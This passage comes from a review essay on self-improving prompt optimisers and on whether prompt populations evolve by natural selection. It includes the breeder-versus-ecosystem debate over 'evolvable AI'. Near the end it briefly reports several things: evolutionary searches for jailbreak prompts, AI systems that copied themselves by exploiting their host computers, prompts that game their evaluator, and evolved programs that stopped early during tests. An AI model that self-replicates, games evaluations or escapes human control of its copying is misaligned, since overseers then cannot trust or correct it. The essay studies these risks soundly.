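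A model's weights can also learn the skill of rewriting prompts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to edit the instructions that another copy of the same model follows. The editor sees the current instructions and the results on ten problems, and writes new instructions. Its reward is

r = R(c₁) − R(c₀),

where R(c₀) and R(c₁) are the accuracies with the old and new instructions. Rewarding the final accuracy alone would favour an edit that lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% over one that raises it from 30% to 60%.

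The usual method, GRPO, compares several edits of the same instructions. Suppose the old instructions get 60% and four edits get 50%, 52%, 54% and 56%. GRPO makes the last two more likely because they beat the group's average, even though they score below the old instructions. The new reward makes all four less likely. Averaged over enough samples, the two methods should push the weights in much the same direction, so the paper attributes its method's advantage to a less noisy signal. On BIRD, a set of questions that the model must turn into database queries, training with the new reward led to a score of 67.3%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO and 62.2% for the untrained editor.

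When the editor is in use, a search much like SePO's decides which instructions to edit next. It picks the candidate with the highest value of R + C√(ln N / v), where N is the number of rounds so far, v is the number of times the search has already started from that candidate, and C sets how much to favour neglected ones. After 25 rounds, the scores in percent were:

| Editor or method | BIRD | MMLU-Redux (multiple-choice questions) |
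|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |
| GEPA | 62.8 | 73.0 |
| TextGrad | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 67.3 | 73.3 |

GEPA and TextGrad had to use the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to read failures, so these are not their best possible results. A broader weakness is that every method was scored on the same 50 problems that guided its search, and each reports its best result in 25 rounds. With eight answers per problem, random variation in the answers could give a standard error as high as 2.5 points, and the best of 25 equally good candidates would then score about 5 points too high. Every method has this advantage and the starting instructions don't, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than gains over the starting instructions.

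The 5.1-point difference between the trained and untrained editors on BIRD is decent evidence that an optimiser can get better at optimising prompts, but not that it can improve itself, because an outside training algorithm made the changes and the trained editor never edits itself.

Giving the optimiser a memory has been less successful. Hu's master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studied agents that see each task only once, as they might in real work where a mistake can't be undone. Hu started from *Agentic Context Engineering*, which adds lessons to an agent's instructions in small steps, and let the optimiser that writes those lessons carry information from task to task. In one variant, this memory already held information from repeated attempts made beforehand. On AppWorld, a benchmark with related tasks and recurring interfaces,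 neither variant reliably beat the same system without optimiser memory. With a smaller model, the memory led to a much longer set of lessons and worse results.

SePO and *Learning to Self-Evolve* could test each new prompt and go back to an older one. Hu's agents had no second attempt at a task, so a bad lesson was harder to detect. *Learning to Self-Evolve* also tested a search that always edited the latest instructions and couldn't go back. On one database, its score fell from 56% to below 30% after a series of bad edits and never recovered.

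### Comparing old and new optimisers fairly

A prompt's score can rise even if the optimiser isn't improving. If an optimiser raises a prompt from 40% to 60% in one round and from 60% to 65% in the next, it may have become worse, or it may have become better but had less room to improve the prompt. The prompt and the optimiser changed together, so the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that more runs of the same kind can't separate them either if each state of the system is only ever paired with one version of the optimiser.

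The solution is a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later optimisers the same starting system and budget, then compare the results on tasks not used in the search. SePO comes close to this when it compares its full version with one that lacks self-improvement, because both start fine-tuning from the same task prompts and are tested on held-out questions. *MetaSkill-Evolve* compares a whole run that evolves its optimiser with one that freezes it. This can show that letting the optimiser change was useful, but it is less informative than a swap test because the two runs soon have different prompts to work on.

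Swap tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found 26 that claim a better improvement procedure. Only four of these ran a swap test with matched budgets. Another three ran one without stating that the budgets matched, seven compared an evolving optimiser with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison, and three made none.

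The swap tests had mixed results. In MetaRSI, the original optimiser added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system, and the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. STOP's self-improved program was better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before its changes to its own procedure help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also report an inconclusive test of AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In three runs each as the optimiser, an agent discovered by AIDE² finished at 0.780 and a human-designed agent finished at 0.782.

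### Does the gain carry over to new tasks?

Tao, Wu and Wong argue that SePO learns a general skill. When they left related tasks out of the pre-training pool, the final prompts still beat the hand-written task prompts on all five benchmarks. However, prompts from an agent with no pre-training also beat the hand-written ones on average, so they are the better comparison.

On unfamiliar tasks, the self-improved optimiser was hardly better than the original, and on ARC-AGI-1 it appears to have been slightly worse. Without a related task in the pool, SePO's scores fell by 1.30 points on AIME, 4.95 on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.66 on GPQA. Subtracting these drops from its scores in the table gives about 62.9%, 38.4% and 76.5%, compared with 62.8%, 39.8% and 76.2% for the prompt agent that had never tried to improve itself. Sudoku was absent from every pool, and SePO scored 99.90% on it with self-improvement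 and 99.95% without.

SePO as a whole does work with other models. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the prompt agent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the task agent, it raised the average from 67.95% to 70.08%. Tao, Wu and Wong didn't repeat the test without self-improvement for this pair, so they can't say how much of the 2.13-point gain came from self-improvement.

*Learning to Self-Evolve* provides stronger evidence of transfer, but between more similar tasks. The editor trained on some databases and also worked on others. It also improved the instructions for a different model specialised in database queries, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, raising its accuracy from 57.7% to 64.4%. But an untrained editor might have achieved much of this, as one did for Qwen, and Chen, Xu and colleagues didn't run one for comparison. They also trained separate editors for database queries and general questions, so the results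 don't show that a single editor can learn to improve every kind of prompt.

How much can carry over from one task to another depends on what the tasks have in common. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that their gains were smaller on MMLU-Redux because its questions share little, whereas all the questions about one database use the same tables and columns. Hu's thesis reports a similar result. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark than AppWorld, adding lessons brought no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt.

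Hu then examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, using an automated workflow that checked the benchmark's internal files and records of the agents' attempts. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also had good evidence of a mistake by the agent. Because the sample includes only tasks with many failures, it doesn't show how common faulty tasks are in Toolathlon as a whole. In the other 39 tasks, the audit found no supported mistake by the agent, but a reflective optimiser would still try to draw a lesson from the failed score. Improving the optimiser might only make it better at explaining failures that no instruction could have prevented.

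### Does each gain make the next one larger?

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this question easier to test by defining a "recursive gain". A system achieves one when it helps build a successor that is better at making the next improvement, either because the successor needs less work for a similar step forward or because it gets further on the same resources. Self-improvement counts as recursive only if this keeps happening along a chain of systems, each helping to build the next. Faster progress alone isn't enough, because more computing or parallel work can speed up progress even while each improvement takes more effort.

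Chen, Zhu and Zheng would therefore require repeated swap tests in which the optimiser's advantage keeps growing. Their audit didn't measure how many studies meet this standard. A few of the studies tested optimisers from several successive rounds on the same starting system. Later optimisers generally did better, but the audit doesn't record whether the improvement from one optimiser to the next grew.

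Running this test on SePO would mean taking the prompt agent from each of the five generations, having it optimise the same task prompts, and checking whether the improvement from one generation to the next keeps growing. This would be difficult at the current scale because pre-training added 1.44 points in total, or about 0.3 per generation, and any growth in that gain would be smaller still. Two of the five benchmarks, MBPP and Sudoku, also end above 96%, which leaves little room for larger gains.

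The broadest assessment is the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026). It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that studies have not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The experiments with prompt optimisers fit this conclusion. None has measured whether improvements compound, and they are too short to rule it out.

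### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a theoretical reason why self-improvement tends to stall. They begin with a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. Von Neumann argued that below a critical level of complexity, each generation of machines is simpler than the last, but that machines above this level can build others at least as complex as themselves.

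Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. It also carries a description of all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate this description, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The description serves both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, much like the system prompt in SePO's pre-training.

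A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that programs can refer to themselves in a similar way. Let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from it:

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e),

where φ stands for what a program computes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and rewrites the program to do better. By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to its own code. Its output is a new program, which can do the same again.

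They call the ability to simulate and evaluate oneself in this way introspection. They conjecture that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with an introspective structure. In their judgement, current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor and predict some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings or full power to change them. On this view, today's loops improve a system only partially, or depend on outside tests to keep it from getting worse.

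Kleene's theorem proves that self-examining programs exist, but not that a system must examine itself to keep improving, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge is a conjecture. Their account of von Neumann's machine contains a possible counterexample. If random errors alter the machine's description and the altered machines compete, selection can produce more capable machines even though none of them simulates itself. Prompt optimisers can also use selection instead of self-knowledge, as SePO does when it tests rewrites on tasks. Even under the formal model, a good evaluator is still necessary, because a program can rewrite itself indefinitely without performing better.

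It is also unclear which system the threshold would apply to. It could be just SePO's system prompt, which the prompt agent can read and rewrite in full. If it also includes the model that follows the prompt, the agent would need an adequate description of billions of weights, which it can neither inspect nor change. Stalled progress wouldn't prove that the threshold was the cause, since short runs, noisy scores and tasks with little room for improvement would also make a loop stall. A more direct test would be to give one group of optimisers better information about how they work, keep everything else the same, and see whether their gains last longer.

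## Do prompt populations meet the conditions for natural selection?

In most prompt optimisers, the prompt populations meet the conditions for natural selection, at least in the minimal form that biologists use. This doesn't establish how much of the change in the prompts is due to selection, because the model that rewrites them is also more likely to make some changes than others.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970. A population can evolve by natural selection if it has:

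- **variation**, meaning that its members differ in their traits;
- **heredity**, meaning that offspring resemble their own parents in particular;
- **differential fitness**, meaning that members with some traits leave more offspring than members with others.

The conditions don't require genes or cells, so they can apply to any text that has descendants, but they exclude some ways of improving prompts. In its default form, APE writes about 50 instructions and filters them, which gives variation and survival but no descent. Editing a single system prompt for years produces a long line of descent, but without other prompts competing against it.

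### Variation and differential fitness

A language model can easily supply a varied starting population, but keeping it varied is harder because small populations lose variety by chance. In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of this drift, each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the old one. In a population of N members, the probability that two randomly drawn members differ falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. EvoPrompt usually keeps ten prompts. If rewriting added nothing new, a population of that size would lose 10% of its variety per round under this model, and about 35% of the original variety would remain after ten rounds.

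*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies this mathematics to generations of AI models that learn from the output of earlier models. A minimal version, in which each learner trains on its parent's output, reproduces the Wright–Fisher process exactly. Adding verified real data in each generation works like immigration, and its effect depends on the absolute number of real examples rather than their share of the total. Promptbreeder also has a form of immigration, because some of its operators write a prompt from the problem description and ignore the parent's text. If Gilestro's result carries over from models to prompts, a large population needs no more of these new prompts per round than a small one.

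A high score counts as fitness in the biologist's sense only if it gives a prompt more descendants. Fernando and colleagues use a tournament that leaves the winner with two descendants (itself and a mutated copy) and the loser with none. In GEPA, a prompt with a poor average score can still have offspring if it alone solves some question. In both systems, a prompt's wording affects how many descendants it leaves.

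### Do rewritten prompts inherit anything?

Heredity is easiest to measure for a trait that a prompt either has or lacks, such as the phrase "check your answer". One simple measure is

h = P(child has it | parent has it) − P(child has it | parent lacks it).

If rewriting keeps the phrase "check your answer" in 80% of the children whose parents had it and adds it to 5% of the children whose parents lacked it, h is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the model instead puts the phrase into 80% of all children, whether or not the parent had it, h is 0. Most children of parents with the phrase still contain it, but children of parents without it are just as likely to.

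*Language Model Crossover* includes an early test of heredity, using strings of zeros and ones. The model only continues a list of parent texts, so offspring can resemble their parents only if the model picks up what the parents have in common. In the test, the offspring did combine features of their parents. As an invented example, a model that reads 110111, 111011 and 111101 should continue with something like 111110, and one that reads strings of mostly zeros should write mostly zeros.

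This shows that a language model can pass on traits without a copying routine, but binary strings are a favourable case. The model's training data probably gave it few reasons to prefer one string to another, whereas it included a lot of advice about how to word instructions. The offspring also resemble the parents as a group, and a child may have no closest parent, because the process is like estimating a probability distribution from the parents and drawing a new member from it, a comparison *Language Model Crossover* makes. The evidence is less encouraging for instructions in English, since free rewriting fell far short of the requested blend in Chong and colleagues' experiment.

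Natural selection also depends on what happens to differences when parents combine. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring are a blend of their parents, a useful new trait will soon be diluted away. Averaging two random parents does halve the variance in every generation, leaving about 3% after five. Organisms avoid this because they pass on genes whole. Gilestro found both patterns in AI models. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, while combining them so that each kept its strongest contribution preserved that benefit.

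Prompt optimisers also use both kinds of inheritance. GEPA's merge and Promptbreeder's crossover copy whole prompts word for word, as if each prompt were a gene. EvoPrompt has the model combine two texts, and the result depends on the model. Given "Show every step" and "Answer in one line", it might write "Show your steps briefly", which keeps neither parent's idea intact.

### Godfrey-Smith's scale

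Lewontin's conditions give a yes or a no. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), treats the matter as one of degree. Some populations, such as bacteria adapting to an antibiotic, are paradigm cases in which selection can build complex adaptations. Others meet the conditions only marginally, and selection explains much less about them. Five of the properties that separate the two apply directly to prompts:

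| Property | What a paradigm case looks like | Prompt populations |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High, with occasional errors | Perfect for prompts that survive unchanged, much lower under free rewriting |
| Abundance of variation | Many different members | Often only ten to fifty prompts, some of them paraphrases |
| Continuity | Similar members have similar fitness | Patchy: a natural blend of two prompts can score well below both |
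| Dependence on intrinsic character | Members succeed because of their own traits and not by luck | Partial: on a short test, a worse prompt often beats a better one by luck |
| Competition | One member's success reduces the others' | Strong in a tournament, weaker in GEPA, whose pool can grow |

Poor continuity probably does the most harm. Selection builds complex things by keeping a partial improvement and adding to it, which works only if the next version is usually about as good as the last. If changing one word can lower a prompt's score by twenty points, finding a good prompt is little help in finding a better one. Language models reduce the problem by proposing sensible changes, but they can't remove it, because the effects of those changes are still hard to predict.

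### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to copying. Let z be a trait, w the number of descendants a member leaves, and Δz the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its descendants. Bars mark averages over the parents. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if members with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term measures transmission bias, which is the average change in the trait between parent and descendant, with more weight on parents that have more descendants.

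In a hypothetical population of ten prompts, four say "check your answer". Let z be 1 for those four and 0 for the rest, so that its mean, z̄, is the phrase's share of the population, 0.40. The prompts with the phrase leave 1.5 copies each and the others leave 0.667, which averages to one copy per prompt and keeps the population at ten. When the model rewrites the copies, it drops the phrase from 20% of those that have it and adds it to 5% of those that don't.

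Selection turns the four prompts with the phrase into 4 × 1.5 = 6 copies, which raises the phrase's share by 0.20, from 0.40 to 0.60. Rewriting then removes the phrase from 20% of those six copies, or 1.2, and adds it to 5% of the other four prompts, or 0.2. The net loss is one prompt in ten, so the transmission term is −0.10 and the final share is 0.50.

If the model drops the phrase half the time instead, the numbers change as follows:

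| | Selection | Transmission | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase dropped 20% of the time | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Phrase dropped 50% of the time | +0.20 | −0.28 | 0.32 |

At the higher rate, the phrase becomes rarer even though it more than doubles a prompt's number of copies. All three of Lewontin's conditions still hold: the prompts differ, the phrase raises fitness, and h is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, well above zero. So a population can meet the conditions for natural selection while a trait that selection favours becomes rarer. In this example, that happens when the model drops the phrase more than about 37% of the time.

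If prompts with the phrase keep their 2.25-fold advantage over repeated rounds, their share settles at about 66% when the model drops the phrase at the lower rate and about 23% at the higher rate. Without selection, the shares would settle at 20% and 9%. Selection raises the share in both cases, but whether the useful phrase ends up common or rare depends on how often the model drops it when rewriting.

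The equation describes a change after the fact. It can predict the next one only if the rates stay the same, which they may not when the model is given different parent prompts. It also doesn't explain why the model drops a phrase. It is useful because it separates two causes that are combined in a rising average score.

### When the model's habits outweigh selection

Selection is limited by how much prompts differ in the number of copies they leave, and these differences are often small. In the earlier example of EvoPrompt's draw, the best prompt was only 1.14 times as likely as the worst to become a parent. If the phrase gave that advantage in the example above, drawing parents would raise its share by about 0.03, while dropping, even at the lower rate, would reduce it by about 0.06. A model's habits, by contrast, affect every prompt it rewrites, in the same direction every round.

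The market populations in which Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random may have improved without selection. Random removal should make the selection term average zero, so the rise in accuracy came from the transmission term unless it was drift.

Practical optimisers can defend against this by keeping the parents, as Promptbreeder does with the winner of each tournament. Suppose half of all descendants in the example are unchanged parents, while the model still drops the phrase from half of the prompts it rewrites. Of the six copies with the phrase, three survive unchanged and, on average, 1.5 of the three rewritten ones keep it. Rewriting adds the phrase to an average of 0.1 of the other four, so the share of prompts with the phrase rises from 0.40 to 0.46 instead of falling to 0.32. This probably helps explain why SePO did much worse without its archive, and why the search in *Learning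 to Self-Evolve* that couldn't return to older instructions collapsed after some bad edits.

Transmission bias isn't always harmful. Suppose none of ten prompts mentions carried digits, and a reflective optimiser reads their mistakes and adds a line about carrying to six of the ten children. The share of prompts that mention carrying rises from 0 to 60%, but the selection term is zero because the parents didn't differ in this trait. Lamarckian inheritance always appears in the transmission term. A reflective optimiser can therefore improve prompts quickly with very little natural selection, so its success is not evidence that selection on prompts is powerful.

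The round worked by hand earlier was the opposite case. The selection term accounted for all 1.5 points, and the transmission term was zero because one child's gain cancelled the other's loss.

### Copying or reconstruction?

Researchers who study human culture have argued about the same problem for decades. In 1976 Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, ideas and fashions are "memes", which spread from mind to mind by imitation as genes spread by copying. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people usually rebuild an idea from what they see or hear, using their own knowledge and preferences, rather than copying it.

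In one of Sperber's thought experiments, each person in a chain redraws the previous person's drawing. Small errors add up until nothing is left of a meaningless scribble, but a five-pointed star is still a good star at the end, because anyone who receives a sloppy one recognises it and draws a proper star. The people therefore supply much of the resemblance themselves. Sperber calls the forms that this process tends towards "attractors".

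A model that rewrites a prompt may produce wording it already knows instead of copying the parent. If it receives "Work thru the sum step by step pls", it will probably return a tidy sentence about thinking step by step. A researcher who sees that sentence persist for twenty generations may conclude that the lineage has preserved it, when the model would have written it for almost any parent. The measure h distinguishes inheritance from this tendency, so a test of heredity needs children of parents that lack the trait as well as children of parents that have it.

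Selection can still matter when people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them exactly. In 2002, Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd used mathematical models to argue that strong attractors can even make culture behave more like genes. If minds pull every variant towards one of a few standard forms, those forms become discrete types that hardly change in transmission. A modest tendency to imitate successful people can then determine which type becomes common.

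For prompts, this would mean that selection can favor some of a model's stock approaches over others, such as planning first or checking at the end, but can't preserve fine differences of wording within an approach. This limit matters if the useful differences are in the wording. A rule with a specific fact in it, like those GEPA writes from feedback, needs to survive nearly word for word. If a model has only one attractor for a task, every lineage will end there, and selection will have no types to choose from. Attractors can be strong enough that Gurkan and colleagues' chains of program mutations kept returning to structures they had already produced.

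### Must a prompt copy itself?

*Evolution at the Origins of Life?* describes the influential replicator view of Dawkins, David Hull and Daniel Dennett, on which natural selection acts on replicators, entities that make copies of themselves. On this view, the discussion so far misses the essential point, because a prompt doesn't copy itself. A program duplicates it, and a model rewrites the duplicate.

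Prompts can't copy themselves unaided, but neither can DNA, which needs enzymes, or a virus, which needs another organism's cell. Godfrey-Smith calls such cases "scaffolded reproducers", which reproduce with the help of machinery outside themselves but still have parents and offspring. Prompts fit this category well. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* makes a compatible point about larger units, that circumstances outside the evolving entities can create their heritable differences in fitness. In a prompt optimiser, those circumstances are the copying program and the evaluator.

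*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* distinguishes replication, the copying of genetic information, from reproduction, the making of a new offspring, and notes that many evolutionary experiments hard-code both. The experiment in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) instead begins with random 32-byte programs and no copying routine. Programs interact in pairs, and random mutations change their code. Those that correctly evaluate a polynomial interact more often.

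Self-replication arose anyway, together with the ability to do the mathematics. Pressure to solve the task made compact copying code emerge sooner, and that code left more memory free for computing. When Richards penalized programs for their running time, they were more likely to evolve a way to stop early during the test while still copying themselves when they met another program.

Prompts in EvoPrompt and GEPA couldn't evolve anything similar, because their wording doesn't affect the copying routine. In Promptbreeder and SePO, some of the evolving text affects how later prompts are rewritten, but it can't change how many copies the program makes or which prompts the program tests.

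Other writers do not require reproduction. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, replaces heredity with retention, which requires only that later versions of an AI resemble earlier ones, whether they are offspring, updates or imitations. In the paper's account of how AI might develop, companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones. The copies have no parent in the ordinary sense, but the copied traits still spread.

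The Price equation partly supports Hendrycks's view, because under it a prompt that merely stays in the archive counts as its own descendant. Retention also describes OPRO better than reproduction, because OPRO's new prompts have no identifiable parents.

Retention still requires the other two conditions. Without multiplication, it can find the best of a fixed set of variants, but it builds on improvements much more slowly. Suppose a good prompt needs two separate changes, and one prompt in a population of ten has the first. If that prompt only survives, the population has one chance per round to add the second change to it. If the prompt multiplies until half the population has the first change, there are five chances per round.

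*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* takes the strictest position, that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate completely without human help. This claim concerns which kind of evolution is dangerous. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions long before it can replicate without human help, and the 2026 dispute over "evolvable AI" is mostly about the gap between these two standards.

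### Breeders and ecosystems

On 20 April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

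Their model of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody specified what they should be good at. Parasites evolved that avoided the resource-intensive work of copying by using their neighbours' code. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites preyed on the first.

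Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt are examples of breeding, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, as are evolutionary searches for jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety training. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider breeding less likely than an ecosystem to end in catastrophe, but not safe. According to a figure that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reproduces, this is because breeders of AI will probably select for cognitive capacity, which may erode people's ability to control reproduction. Breeders of plants and animals have selected for traits that don't affect that ability.

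The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a PNAS letter, "Domesticated, not feral". Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AIs would pose a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. But they also used Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. In the paper's abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, they grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. However, people channel this process and can select for docility.

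Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the letter, applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had presented the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent gets to produce offspring mainly by scoring well on two coding benchmarks that people chose. The same is true of prompt optimisers. SePO's prompt agent rewrites its own instructions, but a version survives only if it does well on tasks that people selected.

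The two sides disagree more sharply about AI systems that many people can copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that widely shared model weights and agent templates already have many selectors with different aims, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan and often without realising it.

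That answer weakens the contrast as much as it defends it, because if breeding can be unconscious, human control over reproduction doesn't guarantee that anybody wanted the result. Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, defines domestication by control over reproduction and classes house cats as only partly domesticated. Biologists dispute even that criterion. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others.

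Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every agent's reproduction in the market that charged for tokens, so it was breeding by Boudry's standard. Wrong answers still spread, even though the payment rule didn't reward them. The breeder scenario identifies who controls the copying, but not whether the evaluator rewards what people want.

### What a breeder can see

In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype". They can observe behaviour in tests, but tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes some risk but replies that breeders for thousands of years chose dogs by appearance and behaviour, with no knowledge of genetics.

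Selection can still miss rare failures, even though the history is right. If a prompt causes a serious error once in a thousand answers, a validation set of 300 questions has about a 74% chance of never showing it. Selection won't remove a flaw that never shows, so an optimiser that tests thousands of prompts can keep a flawed one. A breeder could also miss a dog that bites one visitor in a thousand, but a prompt can run in thousands of copies soon after its test.

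People can read a prompt's genotype, which gives prompts an advantage over dogs and model weights. Someone who read "Do not write a single word" could have guessed that it would harm arithmetic. Reading is less reliable when the effect of a text is hard to foresee, as with Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION". It also takes time, and optimisers are meant to spare people from reading every candidate.

The rejoinder also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues worry that this could lead to an ecosystem, since a system that can arrange its own copying no longer depends on a breeder, though they don't present the copying as a product of evolution. These experiments have little bearing on current prompt optimisers, because a prompt in a search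 survives only if the program keeps it.

A prompt can still exploit the evaluator. APE's "No comment" instructions are about as close to cheating as a prompt can come when a breeder controls its reproduction, because the breeder copies prompts only for their scores. But when agents save instructions and other agents reuse them, the text may spread through convenience or habit without being tested.

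The labels "breeder" and "ecosystem" are too coarse for such mixed cases. Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, but argue that regulators can't use it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. For text that agents pass on, an assessment could start with records of which text each new version came from, what caused it to be copied, and whether anybody could stop the copying.

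## Do improvements accumulate over generations?

A population of prompts can meet the conditions for natural selection without making lasting progress. When its best score rises over twenty generations, improvements may have built on one another, but two duller explanations also fit. A capable model that writes hundreds of prompts will produce a few very good ones, whatever text it starts from. And if the test is noisy, the highest of hundreds of scores will be high partly by luck. The explanations make different predictions:

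| Explanation | Lineages | Independent sampling on the same budget | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements accumulate | The best prompts keep useful changes from several ancestors | Falls behind | Most of the gain remains |
| Repeated sampling | Good prompts appear under almost any parent | Does about as well | Most of the gain remains |
| Lucky measurements | Record scores come from ordinary prompts | Shows a similar apparent gain | Most of the gain disappears |

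Testing on held-out questions can show whether a high score was luck, but not whether improvements accumulated over generations or came from repeated sampling. Telling those two apart requires a control in which the model uses the same amount of compute without building on earlier results.

The shape of the score curve is weak evidence of whether improvements accumulate. In *Relay, Don't Route* (2026), which covers 60 evolutionary searches for programs, the first 20 of 100 generations produced 76% to 79% of the total improvement. Both a lineage that makes its big discoveries early and blind sampling would produce a curve like this. On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is 74% as far above the mean as the highest of 100.

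### How often does a child win by luck?

Suppose a parent prompt and its child both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator scores each on a separate random sample of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The child will score higher than its parent about 46% of the time and tie with it about 7% of the time. If a search tests ten such children and keeps the highest score, that score will rise from 80% to about 86%, even though none of the children is better than the first prompt.

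Fernando and colleagues report how often each kind of mutation in Promptbreeder produced a child that outscored its parent on GSM8K:

| Mutation | Children that beat their parent |
|---|---|
| Write a new mutation prompt from scratch, then apply it | 42% |
| Continue the list of the unit's best ancestors | 26% |
| Revise the inherited mutation prompt, then apply it | 23% |
| Continue the ranked list of the population | 12.7% |
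| Direct mutation | 12% |
| Continue the unranked list of the population | 10.7% |
| Infer a prompt from correct answers (Lamarckian) | 6.3% |

Even the highest rate is below 46%, which suggests that a typical child was worse than its parent. But the fair baseline may be lower, because a parent in Promptbreeder has just won a tournament, and winners tend to have been tested on questions that happened to suit them. If the child is compared with the winning score and the two competitors were equally good, a child of the same quality would beat that score only about 30% of the time. Only the freshly written mutation prompts did better than that. Progress is still possible with low rates, because selection discards most of the failures.

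These success rates give no sign that the inherited mutation prompts contained anything worth keeping. If lineages gradually built up better instructions for rewriting, revising an inherited instruction should work better than inventing a new one, but revision succeeded 23% of the time and invention 42%. Revision did beat direct mutation, which often uses the inherited instruction unchanged and succeeded 12% of the time, so revising may have helped somewhat.

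One run can't prove this, but chance within the run is an unlikely explanation for the 19-point gap. A typical run has 500 to 1,000 reproductions, or roughly 55 to 110 for each operator, and with 80 trials each, the gap would be more than twice its standard error. Promptbreeder also picks its operators at random, which makes the comparison fairer. However, all these trials share one population, so if poor mutation prompts spread through it early, every revision started from a poor prompt. The fresh instructions also draw on a hand-written thinking style, so their advantage may come from outside ideas rather than the absence of inheritance. A better test would give the same parents fresh, inherited and revised mutation prompts in many separate runs, and score the children on new questions.

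### Building on the parent or starting again

*Lineage Is Memory* (Shanglin Yang and Zhan Shi, 2026) is the most direct test of accumulation at the first level, among task prompts. The paper reports 1,750 searches on nine tasks involving prompts or short programs. In one condition, the model edited the best version so far. In the other, it started from the original version every time, and the search kept the best of these separate attempts. Both conditions allowed at most eight evaluations for prompts and twelve for programs, and the final scores came from held-out questions.

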